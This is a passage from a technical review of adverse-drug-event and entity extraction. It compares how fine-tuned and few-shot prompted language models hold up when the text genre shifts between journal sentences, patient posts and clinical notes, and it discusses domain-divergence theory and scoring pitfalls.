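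PsyTAR may have gone through a similar selection. The full corpus has 6,009 sentences, but the version in MultiADE has only 3,169, perhaps because it leaves out sentences with no labelled mention. The PHEE model still does worse on PsyTAR than on CADEC.

The other half of the explanation is that a model trained on PHEE returns too many spans because it never learned when to return nothing. This is plausible on clinical notes. If the model returned one span per sentence, about the rate of effects in PHEE, it could score at most 4.6 on n2c2 even if it found every ADE. Its actual score, 7.7, is not much higher.

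On posts, false alarms can't be the main problem. F1 equals twice the number of correct extractions divided by the sum of the model's extractions and the true mentions. PsyTAR has 1.33 ADEs per sentence. If the PHEE model returned as many as three spans per sentence, an F1 of 6.5 would mean

correct extractions per sentence = 0.065 × (3 + 1.33) / 2 = 0.14

which is about 11% of the ADEs. If it returned fewer spans, it found even fewer ADEs. To have found 60% of them and still score 6.5, it would have to return 23 spans in every sentence, and the average sentence has only 19 tokens. The model must be missing most of the side effects, or getting their boundaries wrong. (The calculation assumes that the test set is about as dense as the whole corpus.)

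A better explanation for the posts is that vocabulary carries over more easily from posts to journals than the other way. Patients write "nausea" and "insomnia" as well as "can't keep anything down", whereas journal authors use only the medical terms. A model trained on posts has therefore seen some of the wording in journals, but training on journals exposes a model to little of what patients write. The two models trained on clinical notes also do much better on PHEE than on any corpus of posts, which fits this explanation. The context cues that posts lack could add to the effect, because their absence hurts only a model that relies on them.

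One could check this by counting how many of PHEE's ADE mentions also occur in CADECv2, and then the reverse. A single overlap percentage for the pair would hide any difference between the two counts. The *TwiMed* corpus (Alvaro, Miyao and Collier, 2017) would also allow a test with matched data. It contains 1,000 tweets and 1,000 sentences from PubMed, a database of medical literature, all selected with the same strategy and annotated in the same way. If models trained on the tweets still did better on the PubMed sentences than models trained on the PubMed sentences did on the tweets, neither sentence selection nor conflicting guidelines could be the reason.

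### What theory says about predicting the loss

A hospital with no labelled notes would like to know in advance how well a published model will do. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how bad the result can be. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the amount of text grows, the limit for any classifier h is

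ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

In extraction, ε_T(h) is the share of candidate spans in the target that the classifier labels wrongly, and ε_S(h) is the same share in the source, which anyone with the source corpus can measure.

The term d(S, T) is a divergence, which measures how much the two kinds of text differ for this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source spans and some fraction of target spans. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those fractions across all pairs. It matters because two classifiers can agree on every journal sentence and still disagree on posts. Training on journals gives no reason to prefer either one, but at least one is wrong wherever they disagree.

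Estimating a divergence of this kind takes only unlabelled text. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. The divergence is near 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and reaches its maximum of 2 if it makes no mistakes. Journal sentences and forum posts are so easy to tell apart that the estimate would probably be close to 2. Half of that is 1, so the formula only limits the error rate to about 100%, a limit that any model meets.

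The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can achieve on the source and the target. Conflicting labels raise it. For example, PHEE's and PsyTAR's annotators divide phrases like "hair loss and sexual side effects" differently. If such a phrase occurred in both corpora in the same context, any classifier would get it wrong in one of them. If such conflicts affected 1% of the candidate spans in each corpus, λ would be at least 1%. That could be enough to ruin F1, because ADEs make up only about 1% of the candidate spans even in CADECv2. A low error rate therefore doesn't guarantee a high F1. A model that returned nothing on CADECv2 would have an error rate below 1% and an F1 of 0.

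A large network could avoid some of these conflicts by learning to recognise the genre and apply that corpus's rules. This would lower λ, but the network would need labelled examples of both genres, because it can't learn the target's rules from the source alone.

Ben-David and colleagues expect labels to differ little between domains, and they list entity mentions among what stays largely stable. This assumption is fair for drug names but not for ADEs. A measure computed from the unlabelled text gives the same value for both tasks, so it can't explain why models trained on PHEE do well on the drugs in CADEC's posts and badly on the ADEs.

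### How well divergence predicts the loss in practice

Most practical studies use a simpler measure than the one in the theorem. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each word occurs in two corpora. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

where each sum runs over all words w. The result is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for corpora with no words in common.

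For example, suppose "nausea" makes up half the words in both a journal and a forum corpus. The other half is "developed" in the journal corpus and "awful" in the forum corpus. In the average M, "nausea" has a frequency of 0.5 and the other two words have 0.25 each. "Nausea" contributes nothing because log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0. "Developed" contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 to the first sum, and "awful" contributes the same to the second. The divergence is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5.

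Calderon and colleagues computed this divergence for every pair of domains in their seven tasks, using the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding stop words such as "the". They used rank correlation to check whether pairs with greater divergence also had larger drops. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. These are the results for fine-tuned models.

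| Task | Average divergence | Average drop | Correlation with source drop | Correlation with target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | 0.27 | 23.0 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Title generation | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Question generation | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Natural language inference | 0.32 | 2.7 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
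| Summarisation | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Question answering | 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Divergence predicts the target drop better than it predicts the source drop in every task, which makes sense because divergence doesn't measure how hard the target is. It predicts best in the two sentiment tasks, where the loss is substantial. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the task most like extraction, the correlation is 0.54, which is strong enough to rank domains roughly but too weak to forecast a score.

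The size of the divergence also means little unless we know the task. The question-answering domains are slightly further apart than the aspect-based sentiment analysis domains (0.30 against 0.27), but the average drop is 0.6 points for question answering and 23 for sentiment analysis. And because JS(P, Q) = JS(Q, P), this measure can't reflect the asymmetry between PHEE and the other corpora.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that some knowledge of the target, such as a small labelled sample, is essential for predicting cross-domain scores. Newer work on entity recognition addresses the more modest problem of choosing the best available source. *Selecting and Merging* (2025) describes a method that picks among models from six source domains using raw target text, typically a few hundred samples to measure similarity and ten for a trial evaluation. It still worked in a test with a single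 target sample, but such small samples can make the choice unstable. Adding more source domains did not always help. The method can help the hospital choose among the six models, but it doesn't predict whether the best one will score 70 or 10.

### Does a change of genre cost more than a change of topic?

In *DomainSum*, Yuan and Zhang (2024) compared three kinds of change in summarisation: between genres such as news, medical papers and Reddit posts, between five American news publishers, and between five topics within CNN's news. For each kind, they trained BART and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one domain and tested them on the other four. Performance fell most when the genre changed, less when the publisher changed, and least when the topic changed.

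Vocabulary overlap would not have predicted that order. It was highest between publishers, always above 75%, but models handled a change of topic better, even though the overlap there was mixed. The comparison also has the same weakness as MultiADE, because the task changed along with the text. What counts as a good summary differs by genre (an abstract for a medical paper, a "TL;DR" for a Reddit post). With only one source domain for each kind of change, the result could also depend on the choice of domain.

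For names, changing genre seems to lower scores only slightly more than changing topic. In the news-topic study, scores on the target topics dropped by an average of 8.5 points. In the Yorùbá data, the news model scored an average of 11 points lower than the mixed model across the five other genres. Each dataset was annotated under a single guideline. The languages, encoders and baselines differ, so these numbers are only roughly comparable.

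For ADEs, genre matters far more than topic or guideline. CADEC and PsyTAR differ in topic and guideline but share a genre. On PsyTAR, a model trained on PsyTAR itself outscores one trained on CADEC by 14 points and one trained on PHEE's journal sentences by 62 points.

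## How accurate is few-shot prompting on the same extraction tasks?

When the demonstrations come from the same genre as the test, a prompted model usually scores 10 to 36 F1 points below a model fine-tuned on the same corpus. The two exceptions are on patients' posts and laboratory protocols, and the exception on patients' posts is probably due to how the study counted matches.

Dai and colleagues left prompted models out of the first version of MultiADE, so the evidence here comes from other studies. These studies use different categories and matching rules, so the gap between prompted and fine-tuned models within each study is more informative than the scores themselves. The prompted models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores are now mainly of historical interest.

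### Online posts

*Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?* (Baroian, 2025) compared encoders with GPT-4o on the patient posts in CADEC, using all five of the corpus's categories.

| Model | Labelled examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 64% of the corpus | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 3 short phrases | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5 full posts | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 100 posts | 87.1 |

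GPT-4o's scores, which beat those of an encoder trained on hundreds of posts, are hard to believe. They are well above even the relaxed agreement of 68.7 between annotators on CADEC's diclofenac posts, and the three phrases GPT-4o was given are too few to teach it the annotators' usual choices.

Baroian's prompt includes phrases whose labels contradict the CADEC corpus. It labels the headache in "mild headache from Lipitor" as a symptom, but CADEC uses that category for the reason a patient takes the drug, so the headache should be an ADE. The prompt also labels joint pain caused by diabetes as an ADE, although diabetes is not a drug.

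The scoring is a likelier explanation. GPT-4o returned one label per word, and Baroian compared these with the correct labels without stating whether whole mentions had to match. If the annotators marked "severe pain in both hips" and the model returned "severe pain", strict matching would give no credit, but word-by-word scoring would give a precision of 1, a recall of 2/5 and an F1 of 0.57. The encoder scores, by contrast, are close to strict scores from other studies, such as the 67.7 for ADEs in MultiADE. GPT-4o's training data may also have included CADEC, which has been public since 2015. Baroian checked the results against earlier work and concluded that their validity was not guaranteed.

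It is safer to compare the GPT-4o scores with each other. Fine-tuning on 100 posts raised the longer prompt's score by 8.4 points. The short prompt scored 4.4 points higher than the longer one, and Baroian suspects that the lengthy demonstrations confused the model. GPT-4o also had trouble with the output format, which required exactly one label per word. In an early run, it returned 913 extra labels for one post. If a model skips a word, every later label is assigned to the wrong word, so a prompt that asks for a list of mentions is probably better.

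*PVminerLLM* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) states its matching rule but does not cover side effects. Its 1,137 texts are survey answers and messages between patients and clinics, a third of them written by clinic staff. The task is to find passages about topics such as money problems, emotional support and treatment decisions. A passage counts as correct if the words it shares with a marked passage make up at least 60% of all the words in the two. By this rule, "nausea and vomiting" would match "severe nausea and vomiting", because they share three words out of four.

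| Model | No demonstrations | One | Two | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 55.0 | 66.4 | 68.6 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 54.2 | 63.0 | 67.8 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 35.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 21.2 | 36.0 | 54.1 | 84.8 |

The smallest model scores 16 points higher after fine-tuning than the largest model does with two demonstrations. With two demonstrations, the largest model misses many passages. Its precision is 87.6, almost the same as the 88.0 it reaches after fine-tuning, but its recall is 56.4, compared with 86.1 after fine-tuning. On economic difficulties, one of the finer categories, recall is 23% with two demonstrations and 85% after fine-tuning.

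Without demonstrations, scores on social media can be much lower still. In *Improving Entity Recognition Using Ensembles of Deep Learning*, Li, Viswaroopan and colleagues (2024) extracted vaccine names, dose numbers and adverse events from tweets, Reddit posts and reports to VAERS, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. Their published prompts contain a brief instruction and no demonstrations. GPT-4 had a strict F1 of 26.3, compared with 82.4 for a fine-tuned BioBERT. Tweets make up 92% of the texts, and the paper gives no separate scores for the three sources.

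### Journal articles

PHEE's journal sentences allow a fairer comparison. In *Leveraging ChatGPT in Pharmacovigilance Event Extraction*, Sun, Pergola and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to extract the patient, the treatment and its effect from each sentence. They compared it with Flan-T5-large, a text-generating model with under a billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 2,900 sentences. Exact F1 is the same as strict F1, while token F1 gives partial credit for each correct word.

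| Method | Exact F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, list of categories only | 30.3 | 47.4 |
| ChatGPT, categories explained | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| ChatGPT, 5 random demonstrations | 58.3 | 72.7 |
| ChatGPT, 5 demonstrations with similar meaning | 56.9 | 71.7 |
| ChatGPT, 5 demonstrations with similar structure | 60.5 | 73.7 |
| ChatGPT, 5 demonstrations with shared words | 60.4 | 76.2 |
| Flan-T5-large, fine-tuned | 70.8 | 82.3 |

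These scores include patients and drug names, so they aren't comparable with the 69.0 that MultiADE reports for effects alone with a model trained on PHEE.

Five random demonstrations raised exact F1 by 23.5 points over the best instruction, but ChatGPT still scored 12.5 points below the fine-tuned model. Choosing demonstrations that share words with the test sentence added only 2 more points. That difference could be chance, because Sun and colleagues tested ChatGPT on a single split of the data. For finer details, such as a patient's age or how the drug was given, the same method raised the score from 60.3 to 67.4, compared with 77.6 for the fine-tuned model. Sun and colleagues noticed that the method tends to find sentences about the same drugs as the test sentence, and they think ChatGPT learns more from demonstrations with similar entities.

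However, this method needs far more than five labelled sentences, because it searches the entire training set for the five best matches to each test sentence. Anyone who has that many labelled sentences could fine-tune a model on them. For a team with only a handful, the 58.3 from random demonstrations is the more realistic figure.

The gap is mostly wider on other scientific text. *Bridging the Gap* (Bölücü, Rybinski and Wan, 2025) compared GPT-4, given one example, with models fine-tuned on each of four corpora. The fine-tuned scores use strict matching. The last column is for YAYI-UIE, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on dozens of extraction datasets before this fine-tuning.

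| Corpus | GPT-4, one demonstration | BERT-base, fine-tuned | YAYI-UIE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciERC | 41.1 | 62.8 | 80.5 |
| STEM-ECR | 35.6 | 68.2 | 82.5 |
| MeasEval | 24.5 | 55.4 | 69.7 |
| WLPC | 59.2 | 39.5 | 64.2 |

GPT-4 beats BERT only on WLPC, which consists of laboratory protocols instead of papers. Its categories include pH, size and action, which GPT-4 probably applies much as the annotators did. Two of the categories in SciERC, "method" and "material", are more open to interpretation. But BERT also scores unusually low on WLPC, 25 points below YAYI-UIE, so GPT-4's lead may be due in large part to a weak baseline.

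Smaller open models did much worse than GPT-4 in these tests. With one demonstration, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored between 21 and 30 on the four corpora. A hospital or company that can't send its text to an outside provider should not expect an open model of that generation to match GPT-4's scores.

### Clinical notes

*Beyond the Basics* (Win, Basilakis and colleagues, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on hospital discharge summaries, both with prompts and after fine-tuning. The model had to extract 18 categories of information, such as diagnoses, generic drug names, tests and tobacco use. An extraction counted as correct only if its text and category matched exactly and its position was off by no more than two characters. The model scored 18.1 with no examples in the prompt, 45.6 with six well-chosen examples and 81.2 after fine-tuning on 7,446 sentences.

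The same model produced all three scores, so model size can't explain the 36-point gap. The labelling process might explain some of it. Amazon's medical extraction software labelled the summaries first, and medical professionals then corrected its output. Any of the software's labelling patterns that they left in place became part of the reference labels. A model can learn these patterns from thousands of training sentences, but usually not from six demonstrations.

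Llama 3 was much less accurate with few-shot prompting than with fine-tuning, even on drug names, which transfer relatively easily between genres. With six demonstrations, it scored 64.1 on generic drug names, compared with 93.2 after fine-tuning. With the same prompt, it scored 50.5 on diagnoses.

The prompted Llama 3 mostly returned too many mentions, with higher recall than precision in every prompted setting, whereas the models in the study of patient messages mostly missed passages. Without demonstrations, 7.8% of the mentions Llama 3 returned had a category not among the 18. The best set of six demonstrations reduced this to 1.7%, and fine-tuning to less than 0.1%.

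In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of demonstrations on a much larger scale, testing 95 language models on 87 tasks in nine languages, mostly with text from health records and case reports. Five random demonstrations improved the overall score of 91 models. Wu and colleagues single out entity and event extraction as benefiting substantially. They suggest that such tasks need examples to clarify what the categories mean, while tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as text classification, are less ambiguous.

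Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best entity score without demonstrations, at 49.4. Instructions to reason step by step slightly improved the overall score for only 11 of the 95 models. *BRIDGE* has no models fine-tuned on its individual tasks, so we can't tell from it how much demonstrations narrow the gap to fine-tuned models.

*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026), a review of 83 studies, includes a far higher score. In one study, GPT-4 with "error-correction" prompts reached an F1 of 92.1 on side effects and outperformed fine-tuned Llama and DeepSeek models on the same corpora. This suggests that a carefully developed prompt can sometimes beat fine-tuning. But 92.1 is well above the agreement between human annotators on side effects in CADEC, CADECv2 or the vaccine data, so the corpora may have been unusually regular or the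 matching may have been lenient.

### The number of demonstrations

The first few demonstrations help the most. In the tests on patient messages, the first demonstration raised the largest model's score by 11.4 points and the second by only 2.2. When Win and colleagues tested discharge summaries, going from three demonstrations to six added 2 to 3 points, but going from six to ten did not raise the score and sometimes lowered it slightly. Smaller models may benefit from more demonstrations. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 15 points from its first demonstration and another 18 from its second.

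To choose demonstrations by similarity, Win and colleagues compared sentences either as wholes or token by token, using BioBERT vectors for both. The token-by-token method gave the best result, which they attribute to entity recognition being a token-level task. This is broadly consistent with the PHEE results, where choosing demonstrations by shared words worked better than choosing them by overall meaning.

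A more detailed instruction also helps, but usually less than demonstrations do. On patient messages, Fodeh and colleagues added label definitions, rules for confusing cases and a strict output format to a basic prompt. This raised the largest model's score for finding passages from 47.2 to 55.0 without any demonstrations. On PHEE, Sun and colleagues found that explaining the categories scored 4.5 points higher than only listing them. Asking about the finer details in separate questions took about ten times as long and scored lower than the single instruction that explained the categories.

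### Boundaries and annotation rules

Strict matching especially penalizes prompted models, because a few demonstrations reveal little about where a corpus's annotators put the boundaries. The vaccine study gives both strict and relaxed scores for adverse events. Dividing strict F1 by relaxed F1 gives the share of a model's relaxed matches that have exact boundaries, provided each output matches at most one mention, because the denominator of F1 (the model's outputs plus the true mentions) is the same under both rules.

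| Model | Strict F1 | Relaxed F1 | Matches with exact boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 27.0 | 41.7 | 65% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 26.9 | 40.0 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 63.2 | 64.8 | 98% |
| BioBERT, fine-tuned | 78.6 | 90.5 | 87% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated GPT-3.5's boundary errors. GPT-4 did even worse on the boundaries of vaccine names, where only 43% of its matches were exact. The annotators marked the full name where possible, such as "Moderna vaccine", so strict matching would count "Moderna" alone as an error.

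Medical knowledge doesn't determine whether an extraction should include words for severity. The guideline for the vaccine data excludes adjectives such as "mild", whereas CADECv2's guideline keeps them, so a model needs a rule or an example to get this right.

Still, boundary errors account for only a small part of the gap between prompted and fine-tuned models, because fine-tuned models also gain from relaxed matching. On adverse events in the vaccine data, relaxed matching adds 15 points to GPT-4's score and 12 to BioBERT's, so the gap narrows only from 52 to 49 points. On PHEE, the gap between Flan-T5 and ChatGPT with five word-matched demonstrations is 10 points in exact-match F1 and 6 in token F1. The rest of the gap must come from mentions that the prompted models miss or invent.

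Some of those errors also come from unfamiliar annotation rules. The vaccine annotators excluded family members' symptoms, for example, so a prompted model could correctly identify a relative's symptom and still have it counted as a false positive.

Sun and colleagues found a similar problem when they used ChatGPT to write and label new training sentences. Adding about 2,500 of these to PHEE's training set lowered Flan-T5's exact F1, which combines the main categories and the finer details, from 74.5 to 73.1. They then read cases that the original model got right and the one trained on the larger set got wrong. In the main categories, most were boundary errors, and misunderstandings of the text were relatively rare. They suspect that the single demonstration ChatGPT had for each new sentence is too little to convey intricate annotation rules.

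A calculation supports this. Suppose a rule, such as how to divide a list of side effects, matters in 5% of a corpus's sentences. Five random demonstrations have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including at least one example of it, and ten have a 40% chance. A training set of 2,900 sentences would contain about 145 examples.

Annotation rules can instead be put in the prompt. Baroian cites a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues that did this for clinical text, along with advice on common errors and labelled examples. GPT-4's F1 rose from 80.4 to 86.1, but BioClinicalBERT, an encoder pretrained on clinical notes, still did better. Newer models may follow long guidelines more reliably and miss fewer mentions, but they would still need to be told whether "mild" is part of a side effect.

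## Does few-shot prompting lose less when the genre changes?

Few-shot prompting usually loses much less than fine-tuning when the genre changes. On the task nearest to extraction in the benchmark by Calderon and colleagues, fine-tuned models lost an average of 23 points when the domain changed, and prompted models lost about 3. But prompted models start from a lower score, so a smaller loss does not always put them ahead. In a separate test on entity recognition, a fine-tuned encoder lost 26 points in new genres and still beat a prompted model that lost nothing.

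### What a change of genre means for a prompt

A prompted model's source genre is the genre of its demonstrations. Suppose the test text is the forum post about metformin, "can't keep anything down". The genre changes if the prompt contains four labelled sentences from journal abstracts, but not if it contains four labelled forum posts. Comparing the two prompts on the same test posts gives the target drop directly, because only the demonstrations differ.

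A prompt without demonstrations has no source genre, so the model's single score on each genre counts as both ST and TT, and its target drop is zero by definition. Its scores can still differ between genres, but only because some text is harder for it. If its score falls along with a fine-tuned model's, part of the fine-tuned model's loss is probably due to harder text.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models on seven tasks

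Calderon and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and five open models an instruction and four demonstrations from the source domain. The fine-tuned models had between 2,000 and 50,000 labelled examples from that domain, depending on the task. To reduce the cost, they limited the comparison to three domains and 600 examples per task. The table gives average scores when the source and target are the same domain ("same") and when they differ ("new"). "Fine-tuned" refers to the fine-tuned model that did best on the source domain's development set.

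| Task | Fine-tuned, same | Fine-tuned, new | GPT-3.5, same | GPT-3.5, new | GPT-4, same | GPT-4, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | 74.4 | 47.2 | 52.7 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Sentiment analysis | 95.5 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Summarisation | 63.2 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 64.1 | 64.0 |
| Natural language inference | 91.0 | 89.0 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
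| Question answering | 83.7 | 83.5 | 60.1 | 59.7 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| Question generation | 77.7 | 77.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Title generation | 65.1 | 63.2 | 58.5 | 58.4 | 58.0 | 57.9 |

On aspect-based sentiment analysis, the task nearest to extraction, the fine-tuned model lost 27.2 points in a new domain, while GPT-3.5 lost 0.8 and GPT-4 lost 3.1. As a result, GPT-3.5 scored 4.7 points higher than the fine-tuned model there. GPT-4 scored 0.7 points higher, which is too small a difference to mean much.

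In the last four tasks, the fine-tuned model stays ahead even in a new domain. On question answering it beats GPT-4 by 12 points, because it loses almost no accuracy when the domain changes. A prompt that holds up across domains is worth having only where the fine-tuned model loses a lot of accuracy, as it does on side effects.

The choice of measure matters in the worst cases. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, GPT-3.5's worst source drop was 37.0 points, slightly larger than the fine-tuned model's 35.3, but its worst target drop was only 2.4 points, compared with 32.4 for the fine-tuned model. At least one of the three domains is hard for GPT-3.5, and demonstrations from that domain would hardly have helped.

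Calderon and colleagues write that the fine-tuned models beat every non-GPT model in both settings, but their table contradicts this for this task. In new domains, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 48.6 and the 13-billion-parameter Orca 2 scored 49.2, both above 47.2. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, scored 43.5 and had a worst target drop of 19.4, so a prompted model can still depend quite heavily on where its demonstrations come from.

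### How much text must come from the model's own genre?

A team that processes mixed text needs to know which model does better overall. Let p be the share of incoming text that comes from the fine-tuned model's own domain. With the scores for aspect-based sentiment analysis, the averages are

fine-tuned = 74.4p + 47.2(1 − p)

GPT-3.5 = 52.7p + 51.9(1 − p)

The fine-tuned model scores 21.7 points higher on its own domain and 4.7 points lower elsewhere. If p is the share of text from its own domain, the two models score equally overall when 21.7p = 4.7(1 − p), which gives p = 4.7/26.4 = 0.18. Above about 18%, the fine-tuned model scores higher overall. Against GPT-4, which did slightly worse on this task, the threshold is 3%.

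These models are old, and the answer depends heavily on how good the prompted model is. Each point it gains in both settings raises the break-even share by 3.8 percentage points.

| Improvement over GPT-3.5 in both settings | Share of own-domain text at which the fine-tuned model wins |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| 5 points | 37% |
| 10 points | 56% |
| 15 points | 75% |
| 20 points | 94% |
| More than 21.7 points | Never |

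Better prompting can deliver some of that improvement without a new model. *Label-Guided In-Context Learning for Named Entity Recognition* (Bai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics from labelled training data to choose demonstrations and to pick out words for the model to recheck. On five entity datasets, the method came close to supervised fine-tuning. But in a new genre, those statistics would either describe the wrong genre or require new labels, so a method like this could bring back some of the dependence on the source that prompting otherwise avoids.

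For adverse drug events (ADEs), a fine-tuned model can lose many more points than a prompted one. The model trained on PHEE's journal sentences scores 69 on its own corpus and averages 10 on patients' posts. GPT-4, prompted without any demonstrations, scored 27 on adverse events in the vaccine data. If a prompted model scored 27 on both journal sentences and patients' posts, it would still be the better choice when less than 29% of the text came from journals. If it scored 40 on both, that threshold would rise to 51%.

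Averaging F1 scores in this way is only approximate. In a mixture of forum posts and clinical notes, nearly all the ADEs would be in the posts, so F1 over the whole mixture would mostly reflect performance on posts, even if notes made up most of the text.

A team that can tell the genres apart can send each text to the model that scores better on its genre. With the scores above and an even mix of genres, this would average 63, compared with 61 for the fine-tuned model alone and 52 for GPT-3.5 alone.

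### Entity recognition in news, legal text and social media

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested entity recognition with their benchmark, BOSS. The source dataset for this task is Few-NERD, which has about 188,000 labelled Wikipedia sentences. The target datasets cover Reuters news, legal documents and a mixture of social media such as Twitter and Reddit. The table compares DeBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned on the Wikipedia sentences, with two OpenAI models of the time.

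| Model and demonstrations | Wikipedia | News | Legal text | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on Wikipedia | 79.9 | 69.1 | 48.0 | 45.5 |
| text-davinci-003, none | 39.0 | 47.0 | 35.5 | 32.5 |
| text-davinci-003, from Wikipedia | 48.6 | 57.1 | 46.3 | 42.1 |
| text-davinci-003, from the target | – | 55.8 | – | 40.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, from Wikipedia | 40.2 | 57.0 | 38.8 | 35.3 |
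| GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the target | – | 56.1 | – | 36.4 |

With Wikipedia demonstrations, text-davinci-003 averages 48.5 on the three new genres, the same as on Wikipedia. DeBERTa falls from 79.9 on Wikipedia to an average of 54.2 on the new genres, but it still scores higher than text-davinci-003 in every genre. The prompted model would therefore not be the better choice for any mix of these genres.

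Yuan and colleagues conclude that prompted models should have priority on unfamiliar text. Their results on sentiment analysis support this, since text-davinci-003 beat the fine-tuned model on all three targets, by as much as 27.5 points, but their results on entities do not. The benchmark also favors prompted models, because Yuan and colleagues preferred target datasets on which a fine-tuned model did especially badly. However, the fine-tuned DeBERTa's lead on entities is only 1.7 points for legal text and 3.4 for social media, and a modestly better prompted model would overtake it there.

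The genre of the demonstrations hardly mattered. Replacing Wikipedia demonstrations with ones from the target genre changed the scores by between −1.4 and +1.1 points. Wikipedia demonstrations raised text-davinci-003's score by about 10 points in all four genres compared with no demonstrations. They probably taught the model the output format and the categories, which are useful in any genre, more than Wikipedia's writing style.

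BOSS also shows that a model's score can drop very little across genres because it was near zero to begin with. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, prompted with demonstrations, scored 0.6 on Wikipedia and between 0.2 and 0.8 on the other genres.

### Clinical notes by different kinds of doctor

A smaller change of genre occurs within a hospital, where specialists and generalists write about the same illness differently. In *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*, Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared two models for determining from a note whether a patient with epilepsy had recently been free of seizures. One was a clinical version of BERT that they fine-tuned on 700 notes written by epilepsy specialists. The other was the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, prompted with an instruction and no demonstrations. Each model had to classify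 the whole note as yes, no or unclear, so errors in mention boundaries were not possible.

| Author of the notes | Test notes | Fine-tuned BERT | Prompted Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy specialists | 300 | 84% | 74–76% |
| Other neurologists | 100 | 67% | 76% |
| Other clinicians | 100 | 52% | 49% |

BERT scored higher than Llama 2 on notes by epilepsy specialists. On notes by other neurologists, BERT's score fell 17 points and Llama 2's did not fall, which put Llama 2 ahead. With these figures, BERT would score higher overall if about half or more of the notes came from epilepsy specialists.

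In the last row, however, Llama 2's accuracy fell by about 26 points on notes by clinicians outside neurology, even though it had no source genre. These notes must be harder for it, perhaps because they mention seizures only in passing. BERT's 32-point fall on the same notes is therefore probably due largely to harder text. The 3-point difference between the models on these notes was not statistically significant.

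In this study, adding example notes to the prompt never raised Llama 2's accuracy on the specialists' notes. Three examples lowered it from 76% to 68%, five left it at 76%, and eight lowered it to 61%. This may be partly because whole clinical notes are long and the model could read only 4,096 tokens at a time. The wording of the instruction affected accuracy even more. Across four prompts without examples, accuracy ranged from 50% to 74%, and only the best prompt beat always guessing the most common answer.

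With 140 or fewer labelled notes, BERT did worse than Llama 2 on the specialists' notes, and it was not significantly better until it had 420.

Fine-tuned models tend to keep their lead when the text comes from another hospital but is of much the same kind. *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors for electronic health record studies* reports that a clinical BERT trained to classify the recorded reasons for prescriptions at three Oxford hospitals scored 0.97 there and 0.98 in Banbury. GPT-4, without demonstrations, scored 0.71 and 0.86. It was still 12 points behind in Banbury, although its 15-point rise would make it look remarkably robust if judged only by the change in score between sites.

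*Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports* found a similar result with brain-scan reports from two hospitals. Most of the large language models did worse at both hospitals than BERT-type models further pretrained on hospital text.

### Why prompts lose less

Calderon and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to a prompted model depending less on the source genre, because prompting doesn't change the weights. The likely effect of ADE rates fits this explanation. ADEs are rare in n2c2, so training on it probably makes a model less likely to return them. Four demonstrations can't convey how rare they are, so a prompted model has little chance to learn this bias.

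If anchoring is the cause, more source examples should widen the gap between source and target scores. The evidence is mixed. Adding demonstrations usually raised both scores, and in some cases slightly widened the gap. Fine-tuning on more data widened the gap in text-generation tasks but narrowed it in classification tasks, so more source data can evidently also teach a model things that carry over to the target.

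A second advantage is that a user can rewrite the instruction for each genre. *PromptNER* (Ashok and Lipton, 2023) uses a prompt that defines what counts as an entity in the domain, then asks the model to list candidates and explain why each one does or doesn't fit. Ashok and Lipton tested it on CrossNER, a benchmark in which "deep learning" counts as an entity in texts on artificial intelligence, but "polling" doesn't in texts on politics. For each new domain, they changed only the definition and two examples.

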